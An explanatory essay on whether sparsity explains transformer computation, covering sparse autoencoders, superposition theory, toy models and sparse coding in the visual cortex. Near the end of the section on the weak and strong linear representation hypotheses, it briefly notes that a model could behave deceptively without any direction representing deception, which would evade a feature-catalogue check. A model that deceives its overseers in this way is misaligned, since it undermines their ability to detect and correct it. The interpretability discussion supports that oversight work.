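# Whether sparsity explains how transformers compute, and what sparse autoencoders leave out

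## What is sparse in a transformer, and what counts as explaining it

The transformer is the type of neural network behind AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Engineers choose its architecture and training procedure, but nobody writes the rules by which a finished model turns a prompt into the next word. Those rules are spread across billions of numbers adjusted during training. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out these rules by studying the numbers a model stores and the numbers it computes. Much of this work relies on the observation that, on any given input, most of the parts researchers pick out inside a transformer do little or nothing. This is called sparsity. A list of numbers is sparse if few of its entries are nonzero, and the count of nonzero entries is called L0.

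Researchers disagree about whether the sparsity observed in transformers is the key to how they compute, a side effect of something deeper, or partly a product of the tools used to look for it. The disagreement is hard for outsiders to follow because researchers use "sparse" to mean at least five different things and count at least four different results as explaining a model.

### Inside a transformer

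Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that may run to several thousand entries. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to them. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write one layer as two additions:

h′ = h + Attn(h)

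h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

The running sum h is the residual stream. Since every step is an addition, the stream at any depth equals the original token vectors plus everything that the blocks below have contributed. (Barez and colleagues leave out layer normalisation, a rescaling step, to keep the formula readable.)

Attn stands for attention, which moves information between tokens. Each layer has several attention heads working in parallel. A head compares a "query" computed at one token with a "key" computed at each token it can draw on, and converts the matches into weights that sum to one. It then uses these weights to average "values" taken from those tokens, and adds the result to the stream. For example, if a model has to close a string in Python code, a head can carry forward whether the opening quotation mark was single or double.

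MLP stands for multi-layer perceptron, a block that works on each token separately:

MLP(h) = W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

The matrix W₁ expands the stream into a much longer list, the function σ changes each entry separately, and W₂ brings the result back to the stream's size. An MLP neuron is one entry of the long list, just after σ. In the original transformer, σ was ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, so an inactive neuron's value was exactly zero. Many later models use smoother functions (Meta's Llama 3 uses one called SwiGLU) whose values are often close to zero but seldom equal to it. To count inactive neurons in these models, one has to choose a cut-off.

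Because σ acts on each neuron separately, individual neurons are meaningful units of the computation. The individual entries of the residual stream have no such special status, since one could rotate its coordinate axes, rotate the surrounding matrices to match, and get the same model. The number of zero entries in the residual stream therefore depends partly on the choice of axes.

### Five things called sparse

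- Data are sparse when few of the properties that could occur in an input do occur in it. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), a study of a small artificial network, has an exact version: count the active features in each input, average over inputs, and compare the average with the total number of possible features. The data are sparse if the average is far smaller.
- Features are sparse when the network represents few of them at once. A feature is a property or intermediate variable that the network is claimed to represent, usually as a direction in the space of possible activations ("this text is French", "this bracket is still open").
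- Neuron activations are sparse when few MLP neurons are on for a given token.
- Weights are sparse when most of the entries in matrices such as W₁ and W₂ are zero. This is a property of the stored model and holds for every input alike.
- Circuits are sparse when a small set of connected parts is enough to carry out a particular behaviour.

The number of active features in a layer can differ from the number of nonzero entries in its activation. Suppose the activation is a list of four numbers, and the layer has four features pointing along (1, 1, 1, 1), (1, −1, 1, −1), (1, 1, −1, −1) and (1, −1, −1, 1). If only the first feature is present, at strength one, the activation is (1, 1, 1, 1), which has no zeros. If all four features are present at strength one, they add up to (4, 0, 0, 0), which has three zeros even though every feature is active. Barez and colleagues note more generally that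 sparse features do not imply a sparse hidden state.

Whether a layer's weights are sparse doesn't determine whether its activations are. Suppose four ReLU neurons have the four directions above as their incoming weights, so that all sixteen weights are nonzero. On the input (1, 1, 1, 1), the neurons output 4, 0, 0 and 0, so only one is active. If each neuron instead has a weight of one on its own input entry and zero on the others, only four of the sixteen weights are nonzero, but all four neurons output 1 on the same input.

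To find the circuit for a behaviour, meaning the parts it depends on, researchers ablate a part by removing it or freezing it at its average value, and see what changes. A neuron that outputs 1 on every input is always active, but freezing it at 1 changes nothing, so it is not part of the circuit. A circuit can also be large when activations are sparse. If each input to a task activates just one neuron, but a different one each time, activations are as sparse as they can be, yet the circuit for the whole task can contain thousands of neurons.

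Sparse data do not guarantee sparse features. A page of text rarely involves both chess notation and Finnish grammar, but a model may also track quantities present at every token, such as the token's position in the sentence. Sparse data also do not guarantee superposition, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) defines as representing more features than there are dimensions. In the artificial network of *Emergent phases of superposition*, the features' directions can stay at right angles to one another as long as the network represents no more features than it has dimensions.

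In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers at OpenAI on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero. About 1 in 4 activations were nonzero at the places where the researchers imposed a limit, and the residual stream was rarely exactly zero. For the task of closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark, they extracted a circuit of 12 nodes and 9 edges, where each edge is one nonzero weight. The four components at the center of that circuit had 41 edges to the rest of the network, so even in this model the circuit was sparser than its surroundings. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that a substantial fraction of the remaining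 nonzero weights make sense individually, unlike the weights in ordinary dense models.

"Sparse" also describes mixture-of-experts models, which have many alternative MLP blocks, called experts, and a small routing network that chooses a few of them for each token. Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral Small 4* (2026) describes a model that runs 4 of its 128 experts on each token, using about 6 billion of its 119 billion parameters. The larger model in Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4* (2026) uses 52 billion of its 1.05 trillion parameters, again roughly 5%. Engineers built this sparsity into the architecture, and knowing about it does not explain what happens inside the experts that run. Gao and colleagues classify such models as weight-dense, since almost all of the stored weights are nonzero.

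### How a sparse autoencoder works

In the four-number example the feature directions were given. In a real model a researcher has to find them, and the most common tool for the job is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE: a small separate network trained on activations recorded from the model under study. It has two halves. The encoder turns an activation h into a longer list z, whose entries are called latents. The decoder gives each latent a direction of its own and adds up the directions in proportion to the latents:

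z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = Dz + b

The columns of D, one direction per latent, form the dictionary. There are usually several times as many of them as h has entries. Training adjusts all these numbers to make the following loss small, on average over a large body of text:

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, the sum of squared differences between the original activation and the rebuilt one. In the second, ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the latents' absolute values, and λ sets how heavily that sum counts. The sum stands in for the intended target, L0, which is the number of active latents. Training works by small improvements, and lowering a latent from 0.3 to 0.2 reduces the sum but leaves L0 unchanged.

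For example, suppose h = (3, 4), b is zero, λ is 1, and the dictionary contains three directions of length one: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The codes z = (3, 4, 0) and z = (0, 0, 5) both rebuild h perfectly. The first uses the two axis directions and has a loss of 3 + 4 = 7, while the second uses only the slanted direction and has a loss of 5. The code with the lowest loss for this dictionary is z = (0, 0, 4.5), which decodes to (2.7, 3.6). Its squared error is 0.3² + 0.4² = 0.25, so its total loss is 4.75. An encoder can compute this code in one pass. If its weights are the dictionary directions, h gives the values 3, 4 and 5. Adding biases of −4, −4 and −0.5 turns these into −1, 0 and 4.5, and ReLU sets the −1 to zero.

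Two things in this calculation recur in the arguments about real models. First, the penalty reduced the latent from 5 to 4.5 even though the dictionary contained a perfect match, an effect called shrinkage. Second, and more importantly, the one-latent code has the lower loss only because of the penalty, not because of anything in h. Suppose later layers use the 3 and the 4 as separate variables, say the number of a noun and the tense of a verb. Then the two-latent code is the correct description of what the model has stored, but the loss still ranks it below the one-latent code.

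The penalty can also fall without the latents becoming any sparser. Doubling the slanted direction to (1.2, 1.6) and halving its latent to 2.5 keeps the reconstruction exact and the number of active latents the same, but lowers the penalty from 5 to 2.5. Researchers usually prevent this by fixing the length of every dictionary direction at one.

Most of the variety among SAEs lies in how they enforce sparsity:

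- The L1 penalty, the one in the loss above, charges for the size of every latent, which pushes weak latents to zero and shrinks the rest.
- TopK keeps the k largest encoder values for each input and sets all others to zero, with no penalty term.
- BatchTopK, which Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) introduced in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, applies the budget to a whole batch of inputs, so that a complicated input can have more than k active latents and a simple one fewer.
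- JumpReLU, the subject of *Jumping Ahead* (2024) by Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, gives each latent its own learned threshold and passes on any value above the threshold unchanged.

In the worked example, TopK with k = 1 would keep the activation at 5 and reconstruct (3, 4) exactly, as would JumpReLU with a threshold of 4.5 on each latent. Both methods avoid shrinkage but don't address the choice between one latent and two.

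Whoever trains an SAE chooses how sparse it is, so a low L0 is not by itself a discovery about the model. Barez and colleagues give 32 to 150 as the common range for k, and a TopK SAE with k = 32 will return at most 32 active latents for any input, including random noise. The amount of reconstruction error at a given L0 can be informative, and so can whether the latents correspond to anything in the model.

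### Four kinds of success

"Correspond to anything" is still too vague to test. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) reviews 138 studies of SAEs in language processing and distinguishes four outcomes, none of which guarantees any of the others.

Recoverability is whether the method finds a structure that is known to be there. Testing this cleanly requires knowing the structure in advance, which nobody does for a language model, so the tests use synthetic data. In one experiment that Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss, the data came from 128 known features, and a feature counted as recovered if a latent's direction matched it with a score of at least 0.9.

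Semantic interpretability concerns the descriptions that people or other AI models attach to latents. A description is a hypothesis, and a good one makes testable predictions. If the label is "legal language", the latent should be active on contracts that weren't used to choose the label, and inactive on similar but non-legal text, such as a stiffly worded business letter. In the survey's grading, a handful of the examples that activate a latent most strongly is weak evidence for a label, because many other labels might fit them too.

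Behavioural utility is success on a stated task, so it depends on the task. Lamsiyah and colleagues use language identity as their example. Some researchers want to strengthen the latents that mark a text as French or German so that the model answers in that language. Others delete the same kind of information so that a search engine can match documents across languages. Both uses can succeed without establishing how the original model handles French.

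The last of the four, mechanistic faithfulness, is whether an explanation identifies computations that the original model uses. It is the hardest to establish, because editing a feature can change the output in the predicted way even if the model was not using that feature. Lamsiyah and colleagues show why with a three-number example, built on a 2024 argument by Makelov and colleagues.

Suppose the model's output is the sum of the second and third numbers in its activation. Input A gives the activation (2, 0, 1) and therefore the output 1. Input B gives (0, 0, 0) and the output 0. The first number differs between the two inputs, but no later step uses it. The second would affect the output, but it is zero on both inputs. The difference in output therefore comes entirely from the third. A researcher who suspects that the direction (1, 1, 0) is responsible for this difference tests the idea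 by copying A's component along that direction into B. B's activation becomes (1, 1, 0) and its output rises from 0 to 1, as the hypothesis predicted.

The hypothesis is still wrong, because the third number never changed. The edit took a signal from a number that the model ignores and wrote it into a number that the model normally leaves at zero. This created a route that did not exist before the experiment. A latent aligned with (1, 1, 0) would distinguish A from B, could be given a sensible label and would let us control the model, all without taking part in the model's computation. Lamsiyah and colleagues offer this as an illustration and do not suggest that every SAE behaves this way. How often real SAEs do is an empirical question.

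The opposite error is also possible. If a model has two redundant routes to the same answer, removing a feature on one of them may not change the output, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that the feature was unused.

### Three claims about sparsity

With these distinctions in hand, the question of whether sparsity explains how transformers compute becomes three claims of rising strength.

1. Sparsity describes the network. For some choice of parts, few are active or connected at a time.
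2. Sparsity is enough to explain the network. An account in terms of those few parts says what the model computes and how, with nothing important left over.
3. Sparsity is why the network is built as it is. The model has its structure because sparse data, or some advantage of sparse computation, made training settle there.

The descriptive claim is the easiest to defend, but it needs to specify what is being counted and along which axes. As the four-number example showed, the same activation can be sparse in features and dense in coordinates. Without those details, no evidence could contradict the claim that transformers are sparse.

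Sparsity is enough only if the sparse account is both mechanistically faithful and complete. An account can fail because it includes variables the model does not use, as in the three-number example, or because it includes the right ones but leaves out much of the rest. Gao and colleagues raise a version of the first concern when they warn that circuits built from a learned sparse dictionary may partly reflect the chosen abstraction. They avoid the dictionary by making the weights sparse from the start, but then the model they explain is not an ordinary one.

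A good sparse description of a network does not establish the causal claim, which is about how the network's structure arose. A quirk of the training method could make the network's features sparse without benefiting the computation, and a sparse description could still be accurate and complete. Testing the causal claim requires changing the conditions, for instance by training on denser data or under different constraints, and seeing whether the structure changes too.

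Gao and colleagues trained transformers with sparse weights. These models needed circuits roughly 16 times smaller than those of dense models with the same pretraining loss. But making the weights sparser at a fixed model size reduced their capability, and the models were very inefficient to train and run. Ordinary training does not produce weights this sparse, so if sparsity explains the structure of ordinary transformers, it must be found somewhere other than in the raw weights. The most influential proposal is that a dense network approximates a much larger sparse one, whose features overlap in the space available.

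## The case that transformers compute with many sparse features

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) conjectures that the networks we observe in practice are "noisily simulating larger, highly sparse networks". The larger network would have one neuron for every feature, most of its neurons would be off on any given input, and no feature would interfere with any other. If the conjecture is right, activations are dense and neurons are polysemantic because the larger network has been compressed, and a tool that undid the compression would reveal a simpler network. SAEs are an attempt to build that tool.

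The conjecture starts from the observation that a layer has only a few thousand dimensions, but a language model can improve its predictions by tracking far more things than that, such as particular people, programming languages and legal phrases. Most of these things are absent most of the time. For example, very few tokens refer to Martin Luther King (Elhage et al.).

A space with d dimensions can hold at most d directions at right angles to one another, but if the angles may deviate slightly, the number of directions that fit grows exponentially with d. A network that tolerates small errors can therefore assign directions to far more features than it has dimensions, and the errors stay small as long as few features are present together. A neuron in the next layer can pick out any one of these directions in a single step, because it takes a weighted sum of its inputs.

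### A network small enough to inspect

To see whether training finds this arrangement, Elhage and colleagues built a network whose features they knew in advance. The input x is a list of n made-up features. Each one is zero with probability S and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. A matrix W compresses the list to d numbers, where d is smaller than n, and the same matrix, transposed, expands it again:

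h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The column of W that belongs to feature i, written Wᵢ, is that feature's direction. The entry of WᵀW in row i and column j is the overlap between two directions, which is the amount by which feature j disturbs the readout of feature i. Training makes the following loss small over many inputs:

loss = Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

The weight Iᵢ is the importance of feature i. These weights reflect that some features improve a real model's predictions more than others.

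Without the ReLU, the network keeps the d most important features at right angles and drops the rest, whatever the value of S, but with the ReLU, the solution depends on how rare the features are. In one experiment with five features and two dimensions, the network with the ReLU stored only the two most important features when all five were always present. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, arranged in two pairs whose members pointed in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon.

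A smaller case shows why rarity matters. Suppose a network has a single number in which to store two features, each independently on (1) with probability p and off (0) otherwise. It can store the first and always read the second as off. This gives a squared error of 1 whenever the second is on, so the average error is p. Alternatively, it can store both in opposite directions, h = x₁ − x₂, and read them back as ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). This is exact unless both are on, in which case they cancel and the network reads both as off, giving a squared error of 2. That happens with probability p², so the average error is 2p². At p = 0.1, the average error is 0.02 when both features are stored and 0.1 when only one is. The two errors are equal at p = 0.5.

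The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* works through this case and adds that the nonlinearity is essential. The best linear readout of h leaves half the variance of each feature unexplained, however rare the features are. A linear probe could therefore score badly on a feature that a ReLU recovers almost perfectly.

In larger toy networks, training makes the same trade-off between the benefit of storing another feature and the interference it causes. When only one feature is on, negative overlaps do no harm because the ReLU sets them to zero, but positive overlaps are more of a problem. If the five directions of the pentagon have length one, neighbours overlap by about 0.31, so a feature that is on makes each neighbour look 31% on. A bias of −0.31 removes this false signal but also reduces the true one from 1 to 0.69. No bias helps much when more than one feature is on. With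 five features, that happens on about 26% of inputs if each feature is absent 80% of the time, and on about 8% if each is absent 90% of the time.

Each feature was dropped, stored in a shared dimension, or stored in a dimension of its own. Elhage and colleagues found that the transitions between these outcomes were sharp, like phase changes in physics. Even when all features matter equally, as in *Emergent phases of superposition*, there is a range in which the network stores more features than it has dimensions but still drops some of them.

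Elhage and colleagues built the toy network to have sparse, independent features, so it could only show what follows if real features are also sparse and independent. They thought the geometric shapes were probably at least partly peculiar to their model, and called it "very unclear" what would generalize to real networks.

### How many features can be on at once

In a real layer the numbers are larger, and random directions are a better first guess than pentagons. Suppose each feature has a random direction of length one in d dimensions, and k features are present at strength one. To read feature i, a neuron takes the dot product of the activation with Wᵢ:

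readout = xᵢ + Σⱼ (Wᵢ · Wⱼ) xⱼ

The sum runs over the other features that are present. The overlap Wᵢ · Wⱼ of two random directions averages zero, and its square averages 1/d. The sum of k independent overlaps therefore has variance k/d, so the noise is typically about √(k/d).

For d = 4096 and k = 64, the noise is 0.125, compared with a signal of 1. For k = 1024, it is 0.5. Suppose a neuron treats a feature as present when the readout exceeds 0.5. The noise is roughly bell-shaped, so an absent feature crosses that threshold about 3 times in 100,000 with 64 active features and about 16 times in 100 with 1,024. In a layer with 100,000 features, that means about 3 false alarms per token in the first case and about 16,000 in the second.

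The total number of features doesn't appear in √(k/d), so storing more features adds no noise to any readout as long as they are off, though it does add candidates for false alarms. Turning more features on makes every readout worse, so the view depends on features being sparse, not just numerous. Noise also grows with a feature's strength. A single feature at strength 10 adds noise of about 10/64, or 0.16, to every other readout.

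These are averages, and some combinations of features are much worse. With d = 4096 the typical overlap is 1/64, so if 64 active features all overlap with feature i in the same direction, their contributions add up to 1, and feature i looks fully present even when it is absent. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports a matching theorem that d must grow almost as fast as k² for one linear map to read every possible combination of k features accurately.

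Compressed sensing, the branch of mathematics that recovers sparse lists from fewer measurements than they have entries, improves on this. It searches for a sparse list that accounts for the whole activation at once, instead of reading each feature separately. A width of about k log(n/k), times a constant, is then enough to recover k active features out of n. For a million features, k log(n/k) is about 620 when k = 64, well below a width of 4096, but about 7,000 when k = 1024, which exceeds that width.

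The guarantee depends on the set of directions, and separating them well isn't always enough. Three directions in a plane at 120° to one another are as spread out as they can be, but they sum to zero. If all three features are on equally, the activation is the same as when all three are off, so no decoder can tell the two cases apart. The standard SAE encoder also doesn't search for a sparse solution, and neither do a transformer's own neurons. So compressed sensing shows that the information can survive compression, but not whether the SAE or the model can recover it.

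All of this hinges on k, the number of features that are really active, and an SAE's L0 doesn't measure that.

### From storing features to computing them

The toy network only has to reproduce its input, but a transformer has to compute new features, for instance by combining "this word is *bank*" with "this text is about rivers". The imagined larger network can explain how the real one computes only if the real one carries out these steps while its features overlap. Elhage and colleagues gave one small example, a network that learned to output the absolute value of each feature despite having fewer neurons than features. Its neurons each helped compute several features, and some cancelled errors that others caused.

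Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) made the question precise in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* by studying the task of computing the AND of every pair of n on/off features when only a few are on. The obvious solution uses one neuron per pair, since ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) is 1 when both features are on and 0 otherwise. For 1,000 features, that takes 499,500 neurons.

Their construction connects each neuron to a random subset of the features and gives it a bias of −1, so it is active whenever at least two features in its subset are on. To read the AND of features 3 and 17, one averages all the neurons connected to both. One of these neurons may also be connected to feature 58, and it will be wrongly active when 17 and 58 are on but 3 is off. Few of the others are connected to 58, so this error has little effect on the average. When the input features are themselves in superposition,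 the number of neurons needed grows roughly as √n.

Errors accumulate when such layers are stacked, so Hänni and colleagues alternate them with layers that clean up the signal, which raises the required width. If real models contain anything similar, small disturbances to an activation should have little effect on the output. Hänni and colleagues cite an earlier experiment that found this pattern in GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, but call it weak evidence.

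In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) proved a lower bound on how wide a network must be if its weights can be set to compute any list of N ANDs. Specifying such a list takes on the order of N log N bits, which the weights must store. A network with a fixed number of layers of width d, and a few bits per weight, can store only on the order of d² bits, so d must be at least about √(N log N). They also give a construction that comes close to this bound, makes no errors, and works for any number of consecutive steps.

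| Task | Required width grows like | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Store N features, few of them active | log N | Cited by Adler and Shavit |
| Compute all pairwise ANDs of n features in one layer | √n | Hänni and colleagues |
| Imitate a deep circuit of width n, with at most k features active | n^(2/3) k² | Hänni and colleagues |
| Compute any chosen list of N ANDs: lower limit | √(N log N) | Adler and Shavit |
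| Compute any chosen list of N ANDs: known construction | √N log N | Adler and Shavit |

The table omits constants, and the rows for Hänni and colleagues also omit logarithmic factors. Those rows don't violate the lower limit, because computing all pairs is one fixed task, whereas Adler and Shavit require a network that can handle any list.

The important difference is between the first row and the last two. A layer of width d can store a number of features exponential in d, but under Adler and Shavit's assumptions, a network of that width can compute only about d²/log d of them. For d = 4096, ignoring constants, that is about 1.4 million, which is still hundreds of times the number of neurons. The theory therefore supports the idea that a network can compute more features than it has neurons, but showing that a layer has room to store a feature doesn't show that it can compute that feature.

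The rates describe networks growing without limit, and they can be misleading at realistic sizes. In Hänni and colleagues' easiest case, where the inputs are not in superposition, the width grows only as the eighth power of log n. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* calculates this as about 25 billion neurons for a million features. Using one neuron per pair of features would take 500 billion, so even in this case the reduction is only about twentyfold, before counting constants.

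In the same paper, Hänni and colleagues proved that a wide enough layer with random weights, without any training, makes all the pairwise ANDs readable by a suitable linear map. This makes interpretability harder, because a readable feature in a trained model may be a by-product that no later layer uses. They explicitly apply this warning to SAE features.

### Whether training finds these solutions

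A construction shows that suitable weights exist, and for a while there also seemed to be a trained example. In early 2025, Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 neurons to apply a ReLU to each of 100 rarely active inputs. It had a lower loss than a network that handles 50 inputs perfectly and ignores the other 50, so it seemed to be computing more functions than it had neurons.

In *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026) traced the advantage to a quirk of the setup. The network's inputs overlapped slightly, and a residual connection carried the overlaps through to the output, so the network was learning ReLU(x) + Mx, where the matrix M mixes each input into the targets for others. When they removed M, the advantage over the 50-input solution disappeared. When they took a network trained with M and trained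 it further without M, its loss went straight back to that of the 50-input solution. They included "probably" in the title because they could not fully explain how the original network worked.

Stefan Heimersheim, that paper's senior author, then helped find a version that does seem to work. *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) removed the residual connection and replaced the squared error with the fourth power of the error. Under squared error, one mistake of size 1 adds as much to the loss as four mistakes of size 0.5. Under the fourth power it adds four times as much, so the model does better by spreading small errors over all 100 inputs.

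In this network, each input activates its own combination of 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 combinations. To test whether the combination identifies the input, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim put one input's activation values on another input's neurons. In every pair they tried, the strongest output was the one for the input whose neurons they used. The best solution without superposition had 26 times the loss of this network.

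Gradient descent can find computation in superposition, but whether it does depends on the loss. When trained with squared error, the same network handled half the inputs and ignored the rest. Language models use a third loss, based on the probability they assign to the next token, and it isn't obvious which of the two cases they resemble.

Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained networks on the pairwise-AND task itself. In the main setup, with 100 inputs of which 3 were on, the solution was unexpectedly dense, with every neuron contributing to every output. Each weight took one of two values, roughly 0.1 or −0.25, apparently at random. For any pair of inputs, the weights sort the neurons into four groups: those with the positive weight on both inputs (A), on the first only (B1), on the second only (B2) and on neither (C). With a bias of 0.05 and both inputs on, a neuron in A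 outputs 0.25 and the others output 0. With one input on, A and one of the B groups output 0.15. With both off, all four output 0.05. The combination 4(A + C − B1 − B2) is therefore 1 when both inputs are on and 0 otherwise, which is the AND.

The same neurons also compute the ANDs of all the other pairs through different combinations, and averaging over many neurons reduces the noise from other inputs. Training produced this design even when there were enough neurons to give each pair its own. The variables are sparse and the computation is simple to state, but no small set of neurons computes any one AND. If real transformers work like this, they will have sparse features without sparse circuits.

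### What the early autoencoders added

In 2023, it was still an open question whether to look for many sparse features. *Decomposing Activations into Features* (Hänni, Mendel and Kozaronek, 2023) compares this idea with the alternative that a layer has fewer features than dimensions, with many of them active at once. The alternative had some success. Researchers had compressed the 256 numbers that the chess program AlphaZero computes for each square into 36 directions, and some of these made sense, such as one for the opponent's available diagonal moves. To test the search for sparse features, Sharkey and colleagues had trained an autoencoder on artificial data. It recovered the known features closely with the right settings, but their results on real models were mixed.

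In 2023, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken et al., Anthropic) and *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham et al.) applied SAEs to small language models and found latents that were much easier to label than neurons. In 2024, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton et al., Anthropic) scaled the method up to Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial model. Adler and Shavit put the number of interpretable features it found at about twelve million. The best-known one was active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and on pictures of it. Templeton and colleagues still thought it likely that they were "orders of magnitude short" of the full set. OpenAI researchers trained SAEs on GPT-4 in the same year.

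These findings made the view popular. They are evidence that models represent many specific things as directions, but weaker evidence for the rest of the view. Hänni and colleagues wrote in 2024 that it was unclear how far the success of SAEs supported superposition, or even whether a significant fraction of features are sparse in practice. Adler and Shavit, writing about the same literature, called sparse features an empirical reality. Hänni and colleagues' position seems safer, because an SAE returns sparse latents whether or not the model's own variables are sparse.

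More recent support doesn't rely on SAEs. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) uses the toy model to explain why wider language models have lower loss. When a network of width d stores nearly all its features in superposition, the squared overlap between their directions is about 1/d, so if interference limits the model, the loss should fall in proportion to 1/d. The exponent fitted to openly available language models was 0.91 ± 0.04, where the theory predicts 1. At 0.91, doubling the width would remove about 47% of the width-dependent loss, instead of half. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* accepts the fit but points out that a matching exponent doesn't identify the mechanism. The overlap was measured in the final step that turns activations into word predictions, with each token treated as a feature, so the measurements provide little evidence about the layers before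 that step.

The features in the 2022 toy models occurred independently, so any overlap between them was harmful. In 2026 Prieto and colleagues studied features that tend to occur together. Overlap between these features can help, because each one is evidence for the other, and related features then form clusters and rings. Defenders of sparse features can accept this, but they have to give up the idea that a good dictionary consists of nearly perpendicular, unrelated directions.

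### The weak and the strong hypothesis

Much of the disagreement about SAEs comes from conflating two versions of the linear representation hypothesis. The weak version is that networks represent many of the variables they compute with as directions. The strong version is that they represent all of them that way. SAE researchers often also assume, separately from either version, that each direction has a single meaning that people can understand on its own, usually by looking at the text that activates it. A large enough catalogue of features would completely describe the model if the strong version and this extra assumption were both true, but not if only the weak version were.

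Plenty of evidence supports the weak version, but the strong version is much more speculative. Finding more directions does little to support it, because ten million labelled features show that a model represents ten million things as directions, but not whether it also computes in other ways.

A system can know something without storing it anywhere as a variable. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called such knowledge tacit. A chess player's mind probably contains some representation of the board, but it needn't contain a stored rule for how knights move. A collection of habits that always produces legal knight moves would be enough. AlphaZero is a more extreme case. If it chooses one move over another because a deep search turned out better, the reason lies in the whole search, and there may be no activation that represents it. In this picture, circuits come first, and features are a by-product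 that circuits sometimes produce.

Elhage and colleagues offer a partial answer. A layer's result is more useful to the next layer if it is stored as a direction, because the next layer can then read it in one step. Other formats generally take more layers to decode. This is a good reason to expect directions wherever one part of a network passes a result to another, but the argument doesn't cover knowledge that is spread over the weights and never passed on as a result. A transformer also has a fixed number of layers, so it can't run a deep search between two tokens. However, a model that writes out long chains of reasoning runs the network thousands of times, and the explanation for its answer may then lie in the whole sequence.

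A second difficulty is that a variable can be essential to a computation but correspond to nothing in the input. A program that repeats a step ten times keeps a counter. The counter doesn't describe anything in the data, and someone who studied only the inputs on which it equals 7 would probably never work out what it was for. A network could store such a variable as a direction, and the usual method of labelling latents, by the text that activates them most strongly, would give a wrong label or none. A latent's role can also depend on context. In one circuit it may mark a noun as plural, while its strongest examples across all text suggest something much more specific.

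Defenders have a better reply to this objection, because their definition never required features to be understandable. Elhage and colleagues considered defining a feature as a property that people can recognize, but rejected the idea because a model that predicts how proteins fold might discover an important chemical structure that nobody yet understands. They preferred to define a feature as a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably represent with its own neuron. A loop counter could meet that definition. The objection therefore counts against a common way of labelling and scoring latents, but not against the theory of sparse features.

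The last objection is that a catalogue of features doesn't explain how the network computes them. Knowing that a model has an Arabic feature tells us little about how it recognizes Arabic. The feature might respond to Arabic letters or depend on grammar, which would be very different mechanisms. A bigger catalogue can even hide how the model works. Suppose a model represents coloured shapes with three directions for colour and three for shape. An SAE with enough latents can instead learn nine, one for each combination, which hides the fact that the model treats colour and shape separately. In the limit, an SAE could have one latent for every example in its training data, which would explain nothing.

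Defenders mostly agree, and regard the catalogue as a first step. Transcoders and attribution graphs are attempts at the next step, which is to describe how later features arise from earlier ones. The theory of computation in superposition likewise treats a layer as a set of rules that turn one group of active features into another. But the features in the catalogue may still be the wrong ones for stating those rules, as the coloured shapes show.

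Whether the strong version needs to be true depends on the goal of interpretability. The weak version is enough for finding out whether a model has a direction for some particular thing, and for watching or editing that direction. Elhage and colleagues also hoped that researchers might one day list every feature in a model and check that none is dangerous. That requires the strong version, because otherwise a model could behave deceptively without having a direction that represents deception.

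## The case that sparsity is a principle behind the architecture

Some researchers treat sparsity as a goal, not just as a fact about features. In their view, a good representation is sparse, among other things, and a good network is one that turns its input into such a representation. If so, it should be possible to write the goal as a formula and derive the network's architecture from it. The most developed attempt to do this produces an architecture close to a transformer.

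### Efficient coding in the brain

The idea comes from neuroscience. Sensory neurons are inactive most of the time. *Beyond ℓ1 sparse coding in V1* credits an explanation to Horace Barlow, who proposed that these neurons represent the outside world accurately while keeping as few of them active at once as possible. Redundancy in natural images makes this possible. If one pixel is bright, its neighbour probably is too, so a code that describes the two separately repeats information. *Neural correlates of sparse coding and dimensionality reduction* points out that when such a code is called "efficient", the word refers to information and not to energy.

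In 1996, Bruno Olshausen and David Field turned the proposal into a model. *Constrained brain volume in an efficient coding model* gives the quantity that such a model minimises, summed over many images:

Σ [I(x, y) − Σᵢ aᵢφᵢ(x, y)]² + λ Σᵢ |aᵢ|

I(x, y) is the brightness of the image at a point, φᵢ is the pattern that neuron i contributes, and aᵢ is the neuron's activity. This is the SAE loss with an image in place of a transformer's activation, except that this model has no encoder and searches for the best activities for each image. After training on natural scenes, the patterns were short edges at particular positions and angles, although the formula doesn't specify edges. Simple cells in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, respond to very similar patterns.

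This result is striking, but it isn't evidence for sparsity alone. Maximising information also produces such filters, according to *Ideal Binocular Disparity Detectors Learned Using Independent Subspace Analysis*. The same paper adds that Ringach found important differences between filters learned by a closely related method and those measured in macaques. Recordings from the cortex also give mixed evidence. *A Sparse Coding Model with Synaptically Local Plasticity and Spiking Neurons* cites reports of sparse activity, dense activity and mixtures of both, and notes that there is no obvious absolute standard for judging them.

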